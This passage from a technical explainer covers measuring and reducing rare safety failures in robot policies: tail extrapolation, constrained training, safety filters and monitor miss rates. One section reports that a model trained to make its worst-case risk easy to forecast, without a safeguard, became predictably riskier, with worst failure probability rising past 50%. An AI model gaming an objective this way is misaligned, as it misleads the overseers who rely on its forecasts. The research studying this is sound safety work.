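Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 ways of carrying out the first of these steps:

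1. Choose a threshold. If it is too low, ordinary episodes distort the fit, and if it is too high, too few remain. Belzile and Davison suggest a minimum of about 20 excesses.
2. Estimate σ and ξ from the excesses.
3. Multiply the share of episodes above the threshold by the formula, and find the cost that has the probability of interest.
4. Test the fit. The estimate of ξ should stay roughly constant as the threshold rises, and the average excess should change along a straight line. Plots of observed against predicted quantiles and formal tests such as Anderson-Darling can reveal a poor match.

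Suppose another robot completes 20,000 episodes, of which 200 have a peak force above 100 N, and the fitted σ is 30 N. The fleet would complete 10 million episodes in 50 days, so the company wants to know what peak force to expect once in that many episodes, which depends on ξ.

| Shape parameter ξ | Median force among episodes above 100 N | Force exceeded in 1 episode in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
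| −0.2 | 119 N | 235 N |
| −0.1 | 120 N | 305 N |
| 0 | 121 N | 445 N |
| 0.1 | 122 N | 749 N |
| 0.2 | 122 N | 1,450 N |

Changing ξ from 0 to 0.2 moves the median by about 1 N but more than triples the extrapolated force. Estimates of ξ are too imprecise to pin down that force. The large-sample formula in Belzile and Davison gives ξ a standard error of (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of excesses, which is 0.07 for 200 excesses and a ξ of zero. The 95% interval is then about −0.14 to 0.14, and the corresponding forces range from about 270 N to 960 N even with σ held fixed.

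Passing the tests in step 4 doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the tests compare the curve only with costs that have already occurred. Belzile and Davison show a fit to daily rainfall in Padua that matches the data well but is very uncertain at the highest quantiles.

A negative ξ needs caution because it implies a maximum that may not exist. Fits to normally distributed data usually give a negative ξ, although a normal distribution has no maximum. In the example, a ξ of −0.2 implies that no force can exceed 250 N, but testers can't use this limit as the ceiling in a CVaR bound because it is only estimated from the data. As ξ approaches 1, the average excess, σ/(1 − ξ), grows without limit. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), which fits this distribution to a policy's losses during training, therefore requires ξ to be below 1 so that CVaR is finite.

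Road-safety researchers use the same theory to estimate collision rates from near misses. They fit the tail of a measure such as time to collision and extrapolate it to the point of impact. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes one such study, which used sensor data from automated vehicles on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. For a kitchen robot, the measure could be the shortest distance between a hot pan and a person.

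Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that earlier studies of this kind needed much less driving than direct testing and agreed with traffic statistics. They also caution that the estimated collision probability depends heavily on which near-miss measure the analyst chooses. A robot company that tries several measures should report the results from all of them, not just the most favourable one.

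### Training an agent so that its tail is easier to forecast

Extrapolation fails when the tail has an awkward shape, but that shape depends on the policy's weights, so training can change it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried training language models and a simulated agent to have tails that are easier to extrapolate in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

Schwarzer and Niekum start from a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues published in 2025. The method gives each task a risk score for how close the system comes to failing on it. It takes the highest scores in a small test set, usually the top ten, and plots each one against the logarithm of the share of tasks that score higher. A straight line through these points predicts the worst score in a much larger deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on eleven existing language models, using real prompts marked as toxic.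 The risk score was the probability that the answer began with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models.

Their training procedure repeatedly splits a large set of tasks at random into a small "fit set" and a large "deployment set". It forecasts the deployment set's highest risk scores from the fit set and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's error. The model could reduce this error by becoming riskier in a predictable way. To prevent this, the main version uses only adjustments that would lower a task's risk score. When the researchers trained without this safeguard, and with a fixed split, the forecast improved but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

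The experiment closest to robotics used a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent must reach a goal and avoid traps. The risk score was regret, the expected reward the agent loses compared with the best possible route. About 0.15% of layouts contained many traps, so a fit set of 96 layouts usually had none, while a deployment set of 1,920 had about three.

| Method | Reduction in squared forecast error | With a correction to the forecast added | Worst regret, compared with before |
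|---|---|---|---|
| Training for an accurate forecast | 14-fold | 52-fold | 1/3.5 |
| Ordinary training for higher reward | 15-fold | 26-fold | 1/2.6 |

A 14-fold reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 3.7 times smaller. Ordinary training did as well on this measure before the researchers added the correction, fitted on the training tasks. The advantage was clearer for a language model that had to keep a password secret, where squared error fell about 60-fold, compared with less than 6-fold for the alternatives.

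The gridworld was simple enough to compute regret exactly, which nobody can do for a real kitchen. In a variant that estimated the score from 1 to 16 sampled episodes per layout, the squared error still fell by a factor of 6.5 to 29.7. But the method needs scores for sets of training tasks as large as a deployment, which for a robot probably means simulation. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on new tasks of the kinds used in training, and did not test it on a physical robot. The method also produces a forecast rather than an upper confidence bound.

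### When a new kind of failure breaks the curve

A tail fitted to forces from known kinds of failure need not describe the forces from a new kind. Suppose all 200 forces above 100 N in the earlier example came from the arm brushing against the dummy, and ξ is 0. Suppose also that the robot falls over in 1 episode in 100,000, with a force of 3,000 N. A test of 20,000 episodes has an 82% chance of containing no fall, and the fitted curve could then pass every test of fit. Under that curve, the chance of a force above 445 N is 1 in 10 million, but falls alone make the true chance 100 times higher.

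Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis of forecast errors includes the case where the fit set lacks a rare, high-risk kind of task that the deployment contains. This omission always lowers the forecast. Their training reduced the problem because the deployment sets used in training contained the rare tasks, but it would not help with a mechanism that was also missing from training.

Testers can look for signs of a second mechanism by watching recordings of the most severe episodes. If the top few have a different cause from the rest, each cause needs its own curve. Testers can also list ways of causing harm that haven't yet occurred, such as falls, and stage them or sample them more often. They can also check the forecast against a later, larger set of episodes, because the worst of those should be about as severe as forecast.

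In a simulator, multilevel splitting can replace extrapolation, with severity as the score. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models that produce extremely long or repetitive answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. For a robot, splitting estimates well above the fitted curve would suggest a mechanism that the curve misses, but this comparison can only reveal mechanisms that the simulator can produce.

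A physical ceiling on force holds even for failures nobody foresaw, provided it covers every way the robot can deliver force. Suppose a fall can deliver at most 3,000 N. If 20,000 independent episodes contain no fall, the 95% upper bound on the rate of falls is 0.015%, and falls can add at most about 9 N to the CVaR of the worst 5%. At that rate, there could still be 30 falls a day across the fleet.

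## Training a policy to fail less often in the tail

When tests show that a policy causes unsafe events too often, developers can retrain it. Most training methods improve an average, such as average reward per episode, which can rise even if rare failures stay as common or become more common.

### Average success and tail safety are different targets

Suppose retraining raises a policy's success rate from 90% to 97% and halves its unsafe-event rate from 0.2% to 0.1%. To detect a change in a rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, testers need about this many trials of each policy:

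*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives them an 80% chance of detecting the change with a two-sided test at the 5% significance level.

| Change | Trials of each policy |
|---|---|
| Success rises from 90% to 97% | about 190 |
| Unsafe events fall from 0.2% to 0.1% | about 23,500 |
| Unsafe events fall from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 2.35 million |

Testers could therefore confirm the higher success rate with 190 trials of each policy and learn almost nothing about safety. There is a 57% chance that neither policy would have an unsafe event in those trials. The chance would be the same if retraining had doubled the unsafe-event rate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

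### Why average-reward training neglects rare events

In reinforcement learning, a robot practises a task, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward for each episode. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to raise the average reward. An outcome that occurs in 1 episode in 100,000 therefore counts for only 1 part in 100,000 of that average.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a completed task. Moving the arm faster would raise the success rate by 0.1 percentage points, but it would also make hot-oil spills ten times as common, from 1 in 100,000 episodes to 10 in 100,000. If each spill subtracts *c* from the reward, the faster motion changes the average reward by

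0.001 − 0.00009*c*

This is positive unless *c* is above 11, so training would favour the faster motion even if developers set the penalty for a spill at ten times the reward for a completed task.

Developers can set a larger penalty for spills, but the training episodes must also include some. The algorithm estimates the average reward from a batch of episodes. With a spill rate of 1 in 100,000, a batch of 1,000 episodes will almost certainly contain no spills, in which case the penalty has no effect on that update, however large it is. When a spill does occur, a huge penalty makes the estimate jump. Developers often cap the size of each update to keep training stable, but this also limits how much the policy can learn from that spill.

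Learning from demonstrations has the same weakness. Training reduces the average difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's, so situations that are rare in the demonstrations have little influence on the weights.

### Four training objectives

Let *R* be the total reward in an episode, *C* the total safety cost and E the average over episodes. *C* might be the number of collisions, weighted by severity. Developers can include *C* in training in several ways.

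| Objective | Formula | What developers choose |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | maximise E[*R*] − λE[*C*] | the price λ of one unit of cost |
| Limit on expected cost | maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d* | the limit *d* |
| Limit on CVaR | maximise E[*R*] subject to CVaR_α(*C*) ≤ *d* | the worst share α of episodes, and *d* |
| Worst case | maximise E[*R*] subject to *C* ≤ *d* in every possible episode | *d*, and which episodes count as possible |

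A task with a limit on expected cost is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The usual way to solve it, the Lagrangian method, penalizes cost with a weight λ that changes during training. After each batch, the algorithm raises λ if the average cost is above the limit and lowers it if the average is below. Developers don't have to guess the right weight, but the method still considers only the average cost.

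That leaves room for severe failures. Suppose developers set a limit of 2 on the average cost, where a knocked-over cup costs 1 and a serious burn costs 1,000. Three policies complete the task equally often:

- Policy A knocks over two cups in every episode.
- Policy B does no damage except in 1 episode in 1,000, when it burns somebody.
- Policy C does no damage except in 1 episode in 100,000, when it burns somebody.

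| Policy | Average cost | CVaR of the worst 1% | Worst case | Burns a day in the fleet of 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 200 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |

All three policies meet the limit on average cost, and B is well below it even though it burns 200 people a day. A limit of 2 on the CVaR would rule out B but not C, because C's burns are too rare to raise the average of the worst 1% much. Only a worst-case limit would rule out both.

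An average-cost limit restricts severe failures a little. If more than 1 episode in 500 cost 1,000, those episodes alone would push the average above 2. The limit still allows 400 burns a day across the fleet.

Developers could instead give each burn a cost of 1 and everything else 0. The average cost is then the burn rate, so they can set the limit to the target rate. But this rate is hard to measure during training. To check that the current policy's burn rate is below 1 in 100,000, the algorithm would need about 300,000 episodes without a burn, and it would have to repeat the check as the policy changed.

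CVaR training also has little data to learn from. With an α of 1%, only ten episodes in a batch of 1,000 belong to the worst share, and with an α of 1 in 100,000, a batch would need 100,000 episodes to include one.

A worst-case objective doesn't require probabilities, but developers have to decide which events are possible. If they assume a person could lunge at the robot from any direction at any moment, the only safe policy might never pick up a hot pan. If they exclude such lunges, the worst-case limit no longer covers them.

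### SafeVLA

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA with a limit on expected cost. They started with SPOC, a policy that had learned to move around houses and handle objects from millions of frames of expert demonstrations. SPOC takes images from two cameras and chooses among 20 actions, such as moving its base 20 cm or closing its gripper.

They gave the robot two kinds of safety cost at each time step:

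- **Object cost.** This is 1 if an object moves or turns more than a set amount during the step and 2 if several do. It covers things the robot should have left alone.
- **Robot cost.** This is 1 if the robot hits something that could damage it.

Neither cost measures harm to a person. The object cost doesn't depend on what the object is, so a cushion counts as much as a glass vase. The algorithm adds up the costs over the episode, so scraping along a wall for 40 steps adds 40 to the total.

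The researchers first wrote the safety requirement as a total cost of zero in every episode. They considered this infeasible to solve directly with reinforcement learning, so they instead limited the average cost to 20% of that of FLaRe, an earlier method that trains a policy for task success alone. They trained with the Lagrangian method for 15 million time steps on each of the two simpler tasks and 25 million on the hardest.

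Those numbers limit which failures the policy could have learned from. If episodes averaged 300 steps, 15 million steps would be 50,000 episodes, which would probably not include an event that occurs once in 100,000 episodes.

The tests took place in simulated houses that the policy hadn't seen in training. There were 200 tests of finding an object, 171 of picking one up and 172 of fetching one from elsewhere in the house. The table gives the success rate and the average total cost per episode for FLaRe, for a version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost, and for SafeVLA.

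| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Fetch an object | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA improves safety by 83.58% over FLaRe. This figure is a reduction in mean cost, from 62.8 to 10.3 when the average costs for each task are added up. More than two-thirds of FLaRe's total comes from the fetching task. Another table in the paper gives higher costs for SafeVLA on two of the tasks, which would make the reduction about 81%. SafeVLA's success rate was also about 3 percentage points higher on average.

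The average cost doesn't show how many episodes were unsafe. An average of 1.9 on the object-finding task could come from two light knocks in nearly every episode or from 60 collisions per episode in 3% of episodes.

SafeVLA clearly beat the fixed penalty, but the researchers tried only one penalty weight. The Lagrangian method also ends up with a penalty weight, so a well-chosen fixed one might have come closer. The method's practical advantage is that developers can set the cost they will accept. When the researchers tightened the limit on the object-finding task from 20% of FLaRe's cost to 10%, the average cost fell to 1.2 and the success rate to 82.2%. When they loosened it to 50%, the average cost rose to 5.9 with almost no gain in success. The average cost stayed within the limit each time.

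Changing the houses' colours, lighting and materials hardly affected the success rates, and the average cost fell on the task of picking up objects. On the fetching task, however, new colours alone raised the average cost from 9.0 to 15.3. The policy may therefore meet a limit on average cost in one set of houses but exceed it in another.

Zhang and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation. They acknowledge this and say that real-world use will also need external protection, such as barriers or filters.

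### The claim about an "upper bound"

The first version of the SafeVLA paper, from March 2025, states that the method cuts the "upper bound of unsafe behaviors" to 1/35 of FLaRe's. The paper describes no procedure for calculating an upper confidence bound, although the phrase suggests one.

The figure comes from comparing the total costs of test episodes. Zhang and colleagues plotted the distribution of these costs for each policy and reported that SafeVLA had no episode with a cost above 10. Their "upper bound" appears to be the highest cost they observed, so 1/35 would be the ratio of two sample maxima. As with contact forces, the highest cost in a test bounds only a quantile of the cost distribution, and later episodes can exceed it.

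SafeVLA also reports reducing the probability of a cost above 10 to zero, but the test supports a much weaker claim. The correlation and significance level reported for these episodes imply a sample of about 190. With no costs above 10 in 190 independent episodes, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such episodes is about 1.6%. At that rate, a fleet that runs 200,000 episodes a day would have about 3,100 of them a day.

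The sample size suggests that the result covers only the object-finding task. It probably doesn't cover fetching, where SafeVLA's average cost was 8.1. With an average that high, some of the 172 episodes probably had costs above 10.

The researchers used the same episodes to argue that SafeVLA behaves equally safely whether or not it completes its task. FLaRe's costs tended to be higher when it failed (correlation −0.39). For SafeVLA, the correlation was −0.18 (*p* = 0.014), which the researchers treated as no correlation because it was not significant at their 1% level. It would have been significant at the more common 5% level, so the safer reading is that the link weakened.

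Zhang and colleagues left the claim about 1/35 out of the abstract of their second version, posted on 31 May 2025. They kept the 83.58% figure and described an "ability to mitigate long-tail risks" without giving a number for it. Their abstract at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, also omits the claim and describes the 83.58% as a reduction in the cumulative cost of violations, wording that matches the calculation.

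### ShieldVLA

Later work has criticised limits on average cost. *VLSA* (2025) describes them as a soft objective that does not enforce physical limits while the robot is running, and proposes a run-time filter instead. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, share the concern but address it in training. They object that the Lagrangian method can make a policy overly cautious everywhere, because it applies the safety penalty even when the robot is far from danger.

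Their method estimates which situations are still safe. It uses a margin, ℓ, that is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it has violated a safety rule. The value of a situation *s*, leaving out a discount factor, is

V(*s*) = max over policies of [min over time of ℓ]

V is the smallest margin that the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible. If a robot is moving towards a wall too fast to stop in time, V is negative, even though the robot's current margin may still be positive. Calculating V is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

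Training works as follows:

1. A vision-language model rates each camera image on a short list of questions. For the navigation robots, these ask how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards it or touching it, how hidden it is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre.
2. A weighted sum of the ratings becomes the margin. Tayal and Nambi calibrate it with one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened.
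3. A second neural network, the safety critic, learns to estimate the smallest future margin after each possible action.
4. If the critic rates the policy's action as safe, the update uses only the task reward. If it doesn't, the update ignores the reward and moves the policy towards safer actions.

The critic learns from stored experience, so it can train on a rare unsafe moment many times instead of once. Tayal and Nambi also look for hazards missing from the list of questions. They find pairs of images in which the safe image was rated worse than the unsafe one, and use a larger model to suggest a question that would have distinguished them. Both steps should help with rare failures, but only those that occurred at least once during data collection.

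Across five navigation and manipulation environments, ShieldVLA reduced cumulative safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. The safety result is again a reduction in a mean, which could leave rare failures unchanged. If a policy has an average cost of 10 per episode, eliminating a failure that costs 1,000 and occurs once in 100,000 episodes would lower that average by only 0.1%. A 57% reduction would therefore have to come mostly from more common violations.

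The reachability formula uses the margin at the worst moment of an episode, but it doesn't optimise for the worst possible outcome, because the critic averages over the outcomes an action can have. Suppose an action leaves a margin of 1 almost every time and −1 in 1 case in 100,000. The average is 0.99998, so the critic would rate the action as safe.

How strongly training favours safer actions also depends on the average cost per episode. Tayal and Nambi report only the safety they measured in tests and claim no guarantee, because the critic learns from limited data and imperfect ratings.

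*SafeDojo* (2026) instead uses a video world model to predict the future safety costs of the policy's actions during training. The robot can then practise handling dangerous situations without causing damage. But world models often understate the failures that small changes to a scene can cause, and a policy can't learn to avoid a cost that the model doesn't predict.

### Training on safe tasks can increase hazardous behaviour

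Training can also make the tail worse when it includes no safety cost. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of simulated scenes that require nearly the same movement but differ in whether it is dangerous. In one pair, the robot has to put a power bank on a tray in the safe scene and on a cooktop in the unsafe one. Another pair replaces a harmless slot with an electrical socket.

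The researchers fine-tuned four VLAs on demonstrations from the safe scenes only. They tested an early checkpoint and the final one on ten pairs of safe and unsafe scenes. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones, although their training included no unsafe instructions. On a pair where the hazard was pouring liquid onto electronics, π0's success rate rose from 0 to 24% in the safe scene and from 0 to 18% in the unsafe one.

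The early checkpoints failed at both tasks because they were clumsy, not because they were cautious. To tell the two apart, Chen and colleagues also recorded whether the robot approached the relevant object and whether it reached a point where the hazard was nearly irreversible. A robot that carries the power bank to the cooktop but drops it just short fails the task without showing any caution.

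These rates apply only to scenes that the researchers chose because they were hazardous. To get a rate for real use, testers would need to know how often people give such dangerous instructions. If 1 instruction in 10,000 were this dangerous and the robot carried out 18% of them, those instructions would lead to an additional 1.8 unsafe events per 100,000 episodes, or nearly four a day across the fleet. The average success rate would have risen over the same training.

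Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with π0 on a real robot arm. They also tried mixing the safe demonstrations in equal parts with demonstrations of refusal, in which the robot approaches the work area and then returns to its resting position. The policy learned to react to superficial cues, and the method failed when the safe and unsafe scenes looked alike or had similar instructions.

### Training on the situations where a robot is likely to fail

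Developers can give rare failures more influence by making them more common in the training data. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, using a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, that had to cross uneven ground. A run counted as a failure if the robot fell, hit its body or thigh with a force above 80 newtons, got stuck or ran out of time.

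The original policy failed in 0.000358 of runs, or about 1 in 2,800. At that rate, ordinary training runs contain few failures to learn from. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network, which they call a criticality world model, to recognise dangerous situations. It outputs a risk score and does not predict images or movements. They used it in a loop:

1. Run the current policy and record its failures.
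2. Train the criticality model on the results, treating the last four time steps before each failure as dangerous. Its inputs are the robot's state, the shape of the ground and a possible bump or hollow ahead.
3. In new runs, score 10,000 possible bumps and hollows, which differ in position, width and height. If the highest score is above 0.3, choose one roughly in proportion to its score. Otherwise, choose one at random.
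4. Resample the new data so that each kind of ground appears about as often as it would with random choice, and use the result to train a specialist copy of the policy.
5. Repeat.

Step 4 uses the same kind of weights as importance sampling to return dangerous situations to roughly their normal share of the training data. The aim is still to improve average performance, but that share now contains many different dangerous situations instead of a few.

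The final system keeps both policies. The specialist takes over when the risk score is above a threshold, and the original policy handles the rest.

| System | Failures per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 3.58 |
| Trained on randomly chosen ground, best of three rounds | 3.57 |
| Guided training, after three rounds | 2.48 |
| Guided training, after six rounds | 2.43 |
| The same system with a lower threshold for the specialist | 1.47 |

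The final failure rate was 59% below the original, but only a little over half of that reduction came from training. The rest came from lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, which put the specialist in control more often. Random training also used different settings and less accumulated data, so comparing against it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing dangerous ground.

The test was large enough to detect the overall improvement. By the formula above, about 89,000 runs of each system would be enough to distinguish 3.58 from 1.47 failures per 10,000, even with ordinary sampling. He and colleagues used about 120,000 runs of each, made dangerous ground more common than usual, and weighted the results accordingly. The small changes after the third round are much less certain.

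A lower overall failure rate can also hide new failures. In matched runs, the system turned 681 of the original policy's failures into successes and 335 of its successes into failures, or about one new failure for every two it removed. These runs overrepresent dangerous ground, so the counts don't give failure rates for normal use.

The result is not an unsafe-event rate, because it counts a robot that runs out of time as a failure, just like one that falls, and does not measure severity. The ground was also chosen at random from a grid of artificial bumps, not sampled from real floors and pavements. If the result did apply to a fleet running 200,000 episodes a day, failures would drop from 72 a day to 29.

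He and colleagues applied the approach to other robots and found that specialist training can harm ordinary performance. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, the original policy failed in 14.4% of episodes, the specialist alone in 16.3%, and the combination in 13.3%. On a real arm tasked with putting a banana on a plate, the estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% to 3.7%, but this result came from 50 weighted trials that were only about as informative as 12 ordinary ones.

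The approach also depends on failures that have already occurred. If the robot has never encountered wet leaves, the criticality model has no examples showing that they are dangerous.

### Checking that the tail has improved

Developers who retrain a policy to fix a known hazard can test the new policy by staging that hazard. In the earlier example, somebody comes through a doorway in 1 episode in 1,000, and the robot spills hot oil on them 30% of the time. Suppose retraining halves this to 15%. Showing the improvement takes about 120 staged doorway trials of each policy, compared with about 157,000 ordinary trials of each.

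The staged trials need doorways and people that weren't in the training data. Otherwise the policy could pass even if it had learned to handle only the doorway it practised on.

Developers also need to look for new failures elsewhere. The doorway fix lowers the overall spill rate from 3 to 1.5 in 10,000 episodes. If the new weights also cause the robot to drop knives in 1.5 episodes in 10,000, the total failure rate is still 3 in 10,000, and doorway trials won't reveal the new problem, however many are run. Ordinary trials could, but there is a 22% chance that 10,000 of them would include no dropped knives.

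Another useful test is to keep one known hazard, such as a child reaching up for the pan, out of training and then test the robot on it. If retraining makes the robot safer at doorways but not with the child, it has probably fixed one situation without making the robot more careful in others.

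## Adding monitors and limits outside the policy

Training a policy makes unsafe events rarer, but some remain. Safeguards outside the policy act on whatever commands it sends to the motors, so engineers can add them to an existing robot and test them separately.

### What each safeguard can stop

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Force and speed limits | Blows harder than the limit allows | Gentle but harmful acts, such as pouring bleach into a drinking glass |
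| Protective stop | Contact with somebody whom a sensor detects in time | Harm that continues after the robot stops |
| Control-barrier filter | Collisions with obstacles whose position it knows | Obstacles the cameras miss, and acts that are dangerous only in context |
| Learned failure predictor | Failures that resemble recorded ones | New kinds of failure |
| Semantic check on the task | Dangerous instructions and plans | Slips while carrying out a sensible plan |

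A semantic check, often run by a language model, assesses the plan before the robot starts to move. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this a decision gate in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. The gate can block a plan or ask the user what they meant. The paper pairs it with an action gate, which checks every motor command and changes those that would break a physical limit.

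### How a control-barrier filter works

A control-barrier filter changes the policy's command as little as possible while keeping the robot out of a forbidden region. The filter in *VLSA*, called AEGIS, protects the robot's hand from one obstacle at a time:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at a camera image and names the object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton.
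2. An object detector finds the carton in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, in case they are errors, and keeps the largest cluster of the rest.
3. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses those points. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the hand.
4. It calculates *h*, the gap between the two ellipsoids.
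5. The policy proposes a velocity. The filter finds the velocity closest to it that satisfies d*h*/d*t* ≥ −10*h*, and sends that to the motors. If the proposed velocity already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it alone.

The condition limits the hand's closing speed, in metres per second, to ten times its distance from the carton in metres. At a gap of 10 cm, the hand may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 2 cm the limit is 0.2 metres per second, and at zero the hand may not approach at all. The simulated robot updates its command 20 times a second, so the hand can cover at most half of the remaining gap in each step. The hand can still move sideways to go round the carton.

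The developers proved that a hand that starts clear of the obstacle can't hit it, as long as the model has picked the right object and each ellipsoid fully encloses what it represents. They tested the filter on 1,600 simulated episodes with an obstacle near the target or in the robot's path.

| | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a collision | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Tasks completed | 57.8% | 67.5% |

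Success rose partly because the robot no longer knocked over objects that then hid the target. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The developers observed that avoiding an obstacle can move the arm to positions that are rare in the policy's training data, where the policy may behave erratically.

The filter cut collisions from 82.9% of episodes to 31.1%. Collisions still happened despite the proof because it covers only the control step, and most of the risk came from its assumptions failing. The developers blame the perception steps, which sometimes chose the wrong obstacle, put it in the wrong place or trimmed away part of it. Other parts of the arm, which the filter ignores, also hit things.

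In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) extend the protection to the whole arm and anything it holds. Their filter maps occupied space with depth sensors. It checks a set of points on the arm's surface and enlarges every obstacle by the spacing between those points so that the surface between them is also safe. On the same benchmark, collision-free episodes rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, so the share of episodes with a collision fell by about 89%. They also ran the filter on a real arm with people and moving obstacles in its way. Their guarantee still requires that the sensors never underestimate an obstacle's size.

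Some filters, including the standard one described in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), have a slack variable that lets them break the safety condition, at a penalty, when they can't find a command that satisfies it. Wilkinson and colleagues put the slack on the task instead, so their robot departs from its planned path before it crosses the barrier. Anybody who relies on a filter's guarantee should check whether the slack is on the safety condition or the task.

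### Multiplying the policy's rate by the miss rate

Let *p* be the probability that the policy would cause an unsafe event in an episode if it had no safeguard. Let *m* be the safeguard's miss rate, the probability that it fails to prevent the event in an episode where the policy would cause one. The rate of unsafe events that get through is then

combined rate = *p* × *m*

If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *m* is 1 in 100, the combined rate is 1 in 100,000. A fleet running 200,000 episodes a day would have 2 unsafe events a day instead of 200.

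This holds only if testers measured *m* on the policy's own failures. Suppose they threw cardboard boxes into the robot's path and the safeguard missed 1% of them, but half of the policy's actual failures involve glass objects that its depth camera can't detect. The safeguard uses the same camera and misses 80% of those failures and 1% of the others. Its true miss rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 1% = 40.5%, and the fleet has about 81 unsafe events a day. This is called a common-cause failure, because one flaw in the shared camera makes both the policy and its safeguard fail.

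An alarm also counts as a miss if it comes too late to prevent the failure, such as when a monitor detects a spill only as the oil leaves the pan.

### What it costs to measure the miss rate

To show with 95% confidence that the monitor's miss rate *m* is below 1%, testers need to see the monitor catch all of 299 policy failures, according to the zero-failure formula. If the policy fails in 1 episode in 1,000, they need about 300,000 ordinary episodes to collect that many failures.

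They could have used those episodes to test the robot with its safeguard switched on. If none of the 300,000 were unsafe, the upper bound on the combined rate would be 1 in 100,000, the same as multiplying gives. Multiplying therefore saves trials only when testers can stage representative failures, or produce them in a simulator, with less effort than waiting for them to occur naturally.

Testers also need to know whether the policy would have caused harm without the safeguard, which they can't see if the safeguard stops the robot. They can instead have the safeguard record its alarms without acting on them, using dummies in place of people. This measures how often the safeguard fails to raise an alarm when it should, but testers must check separately that it can stop the robot in time.

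Testers who multiply two upper bounds have to split the allowed chance of error between them, because the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as large as the sum of their individual chances. Two 95% bounds therefore guarantee only 90% confidence in their product. To guarantee 95%, testers can use two 97.5% bounds.

Suppose 10,000 ordinary episodes with dummies produce 8 unsafe events, and the safeguard then prevents all of 400 staged failures.

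| | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Policy's unsafe-event rate, 8 in 10,000 | 0.158% |
| Safeguard's miss rate, 0 in 400 | 0.92% |
| Product, at 95% confidence or more | about 1.4 in 100,000 |

Ordinary testing would need about 200,000 clean episodes to support that figure. The testers could split the 5% unevenly, as long as they choose the split before seeing the results. Allocating 1% to the first bound and 4% to the second lowers the product by only about 4%.

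The staged failures are the weak point of this estimate. If the testers made them by varying the 8 real failures 50 times each, the 400 are not independent. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 68 independent failures. The bound on the miss rate then rises to 5.3%, and the product to about 8 in 100,000. No statistical correction can account for kinds of failure that didn't appear among the original 8.

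### Failure predictors with guarantees

A learned failure predictor watches the robot's sensor data and raises an alarm when it expects the policy to fail. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a predictor when failures are rare, because at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a predictor that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time.

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) bounds a failure predictor's misses and false alarms separately, as well as its total error. It uses PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a predictor's error in new environments by its error in training plus a penalty. The penalty grows the further training moves the predictor from its starting point, and shrinks with more data. The guarantee assumes that the training environments are drawn independently from the same distribution as those the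 robot will operate in.

The researchers tested the predictor on a drone that needed half a second to stop, so it had to flag a crash at least that far ahead. In one simulated setting, the policy crashed in 25.3% of flights. The predictor's total error was bounded at 12.8% and measured at 10.1%. In 30 real flights across two settings, the predictor caught all 11 that would have ended in a crash and raised 3 false alarms in the other 19. The researchers determined which flights would have crashed by repeating the stopped ones without the predictor. With only 11 would-be crashes, the upper bound on the miss rate is still 24%.

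A later method needs only a person who stops the robot when its behaviour looks unsafe. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, build the alarm as follows:

1. A person watches the policy, usually in simulation, and stops each run that becomes unsafe. The software stores the robot's state at that moment, such as its position and speed or a compressed camera image.
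2. For each of the *N* stored states, the software measures the distance to the nearest other stored state.
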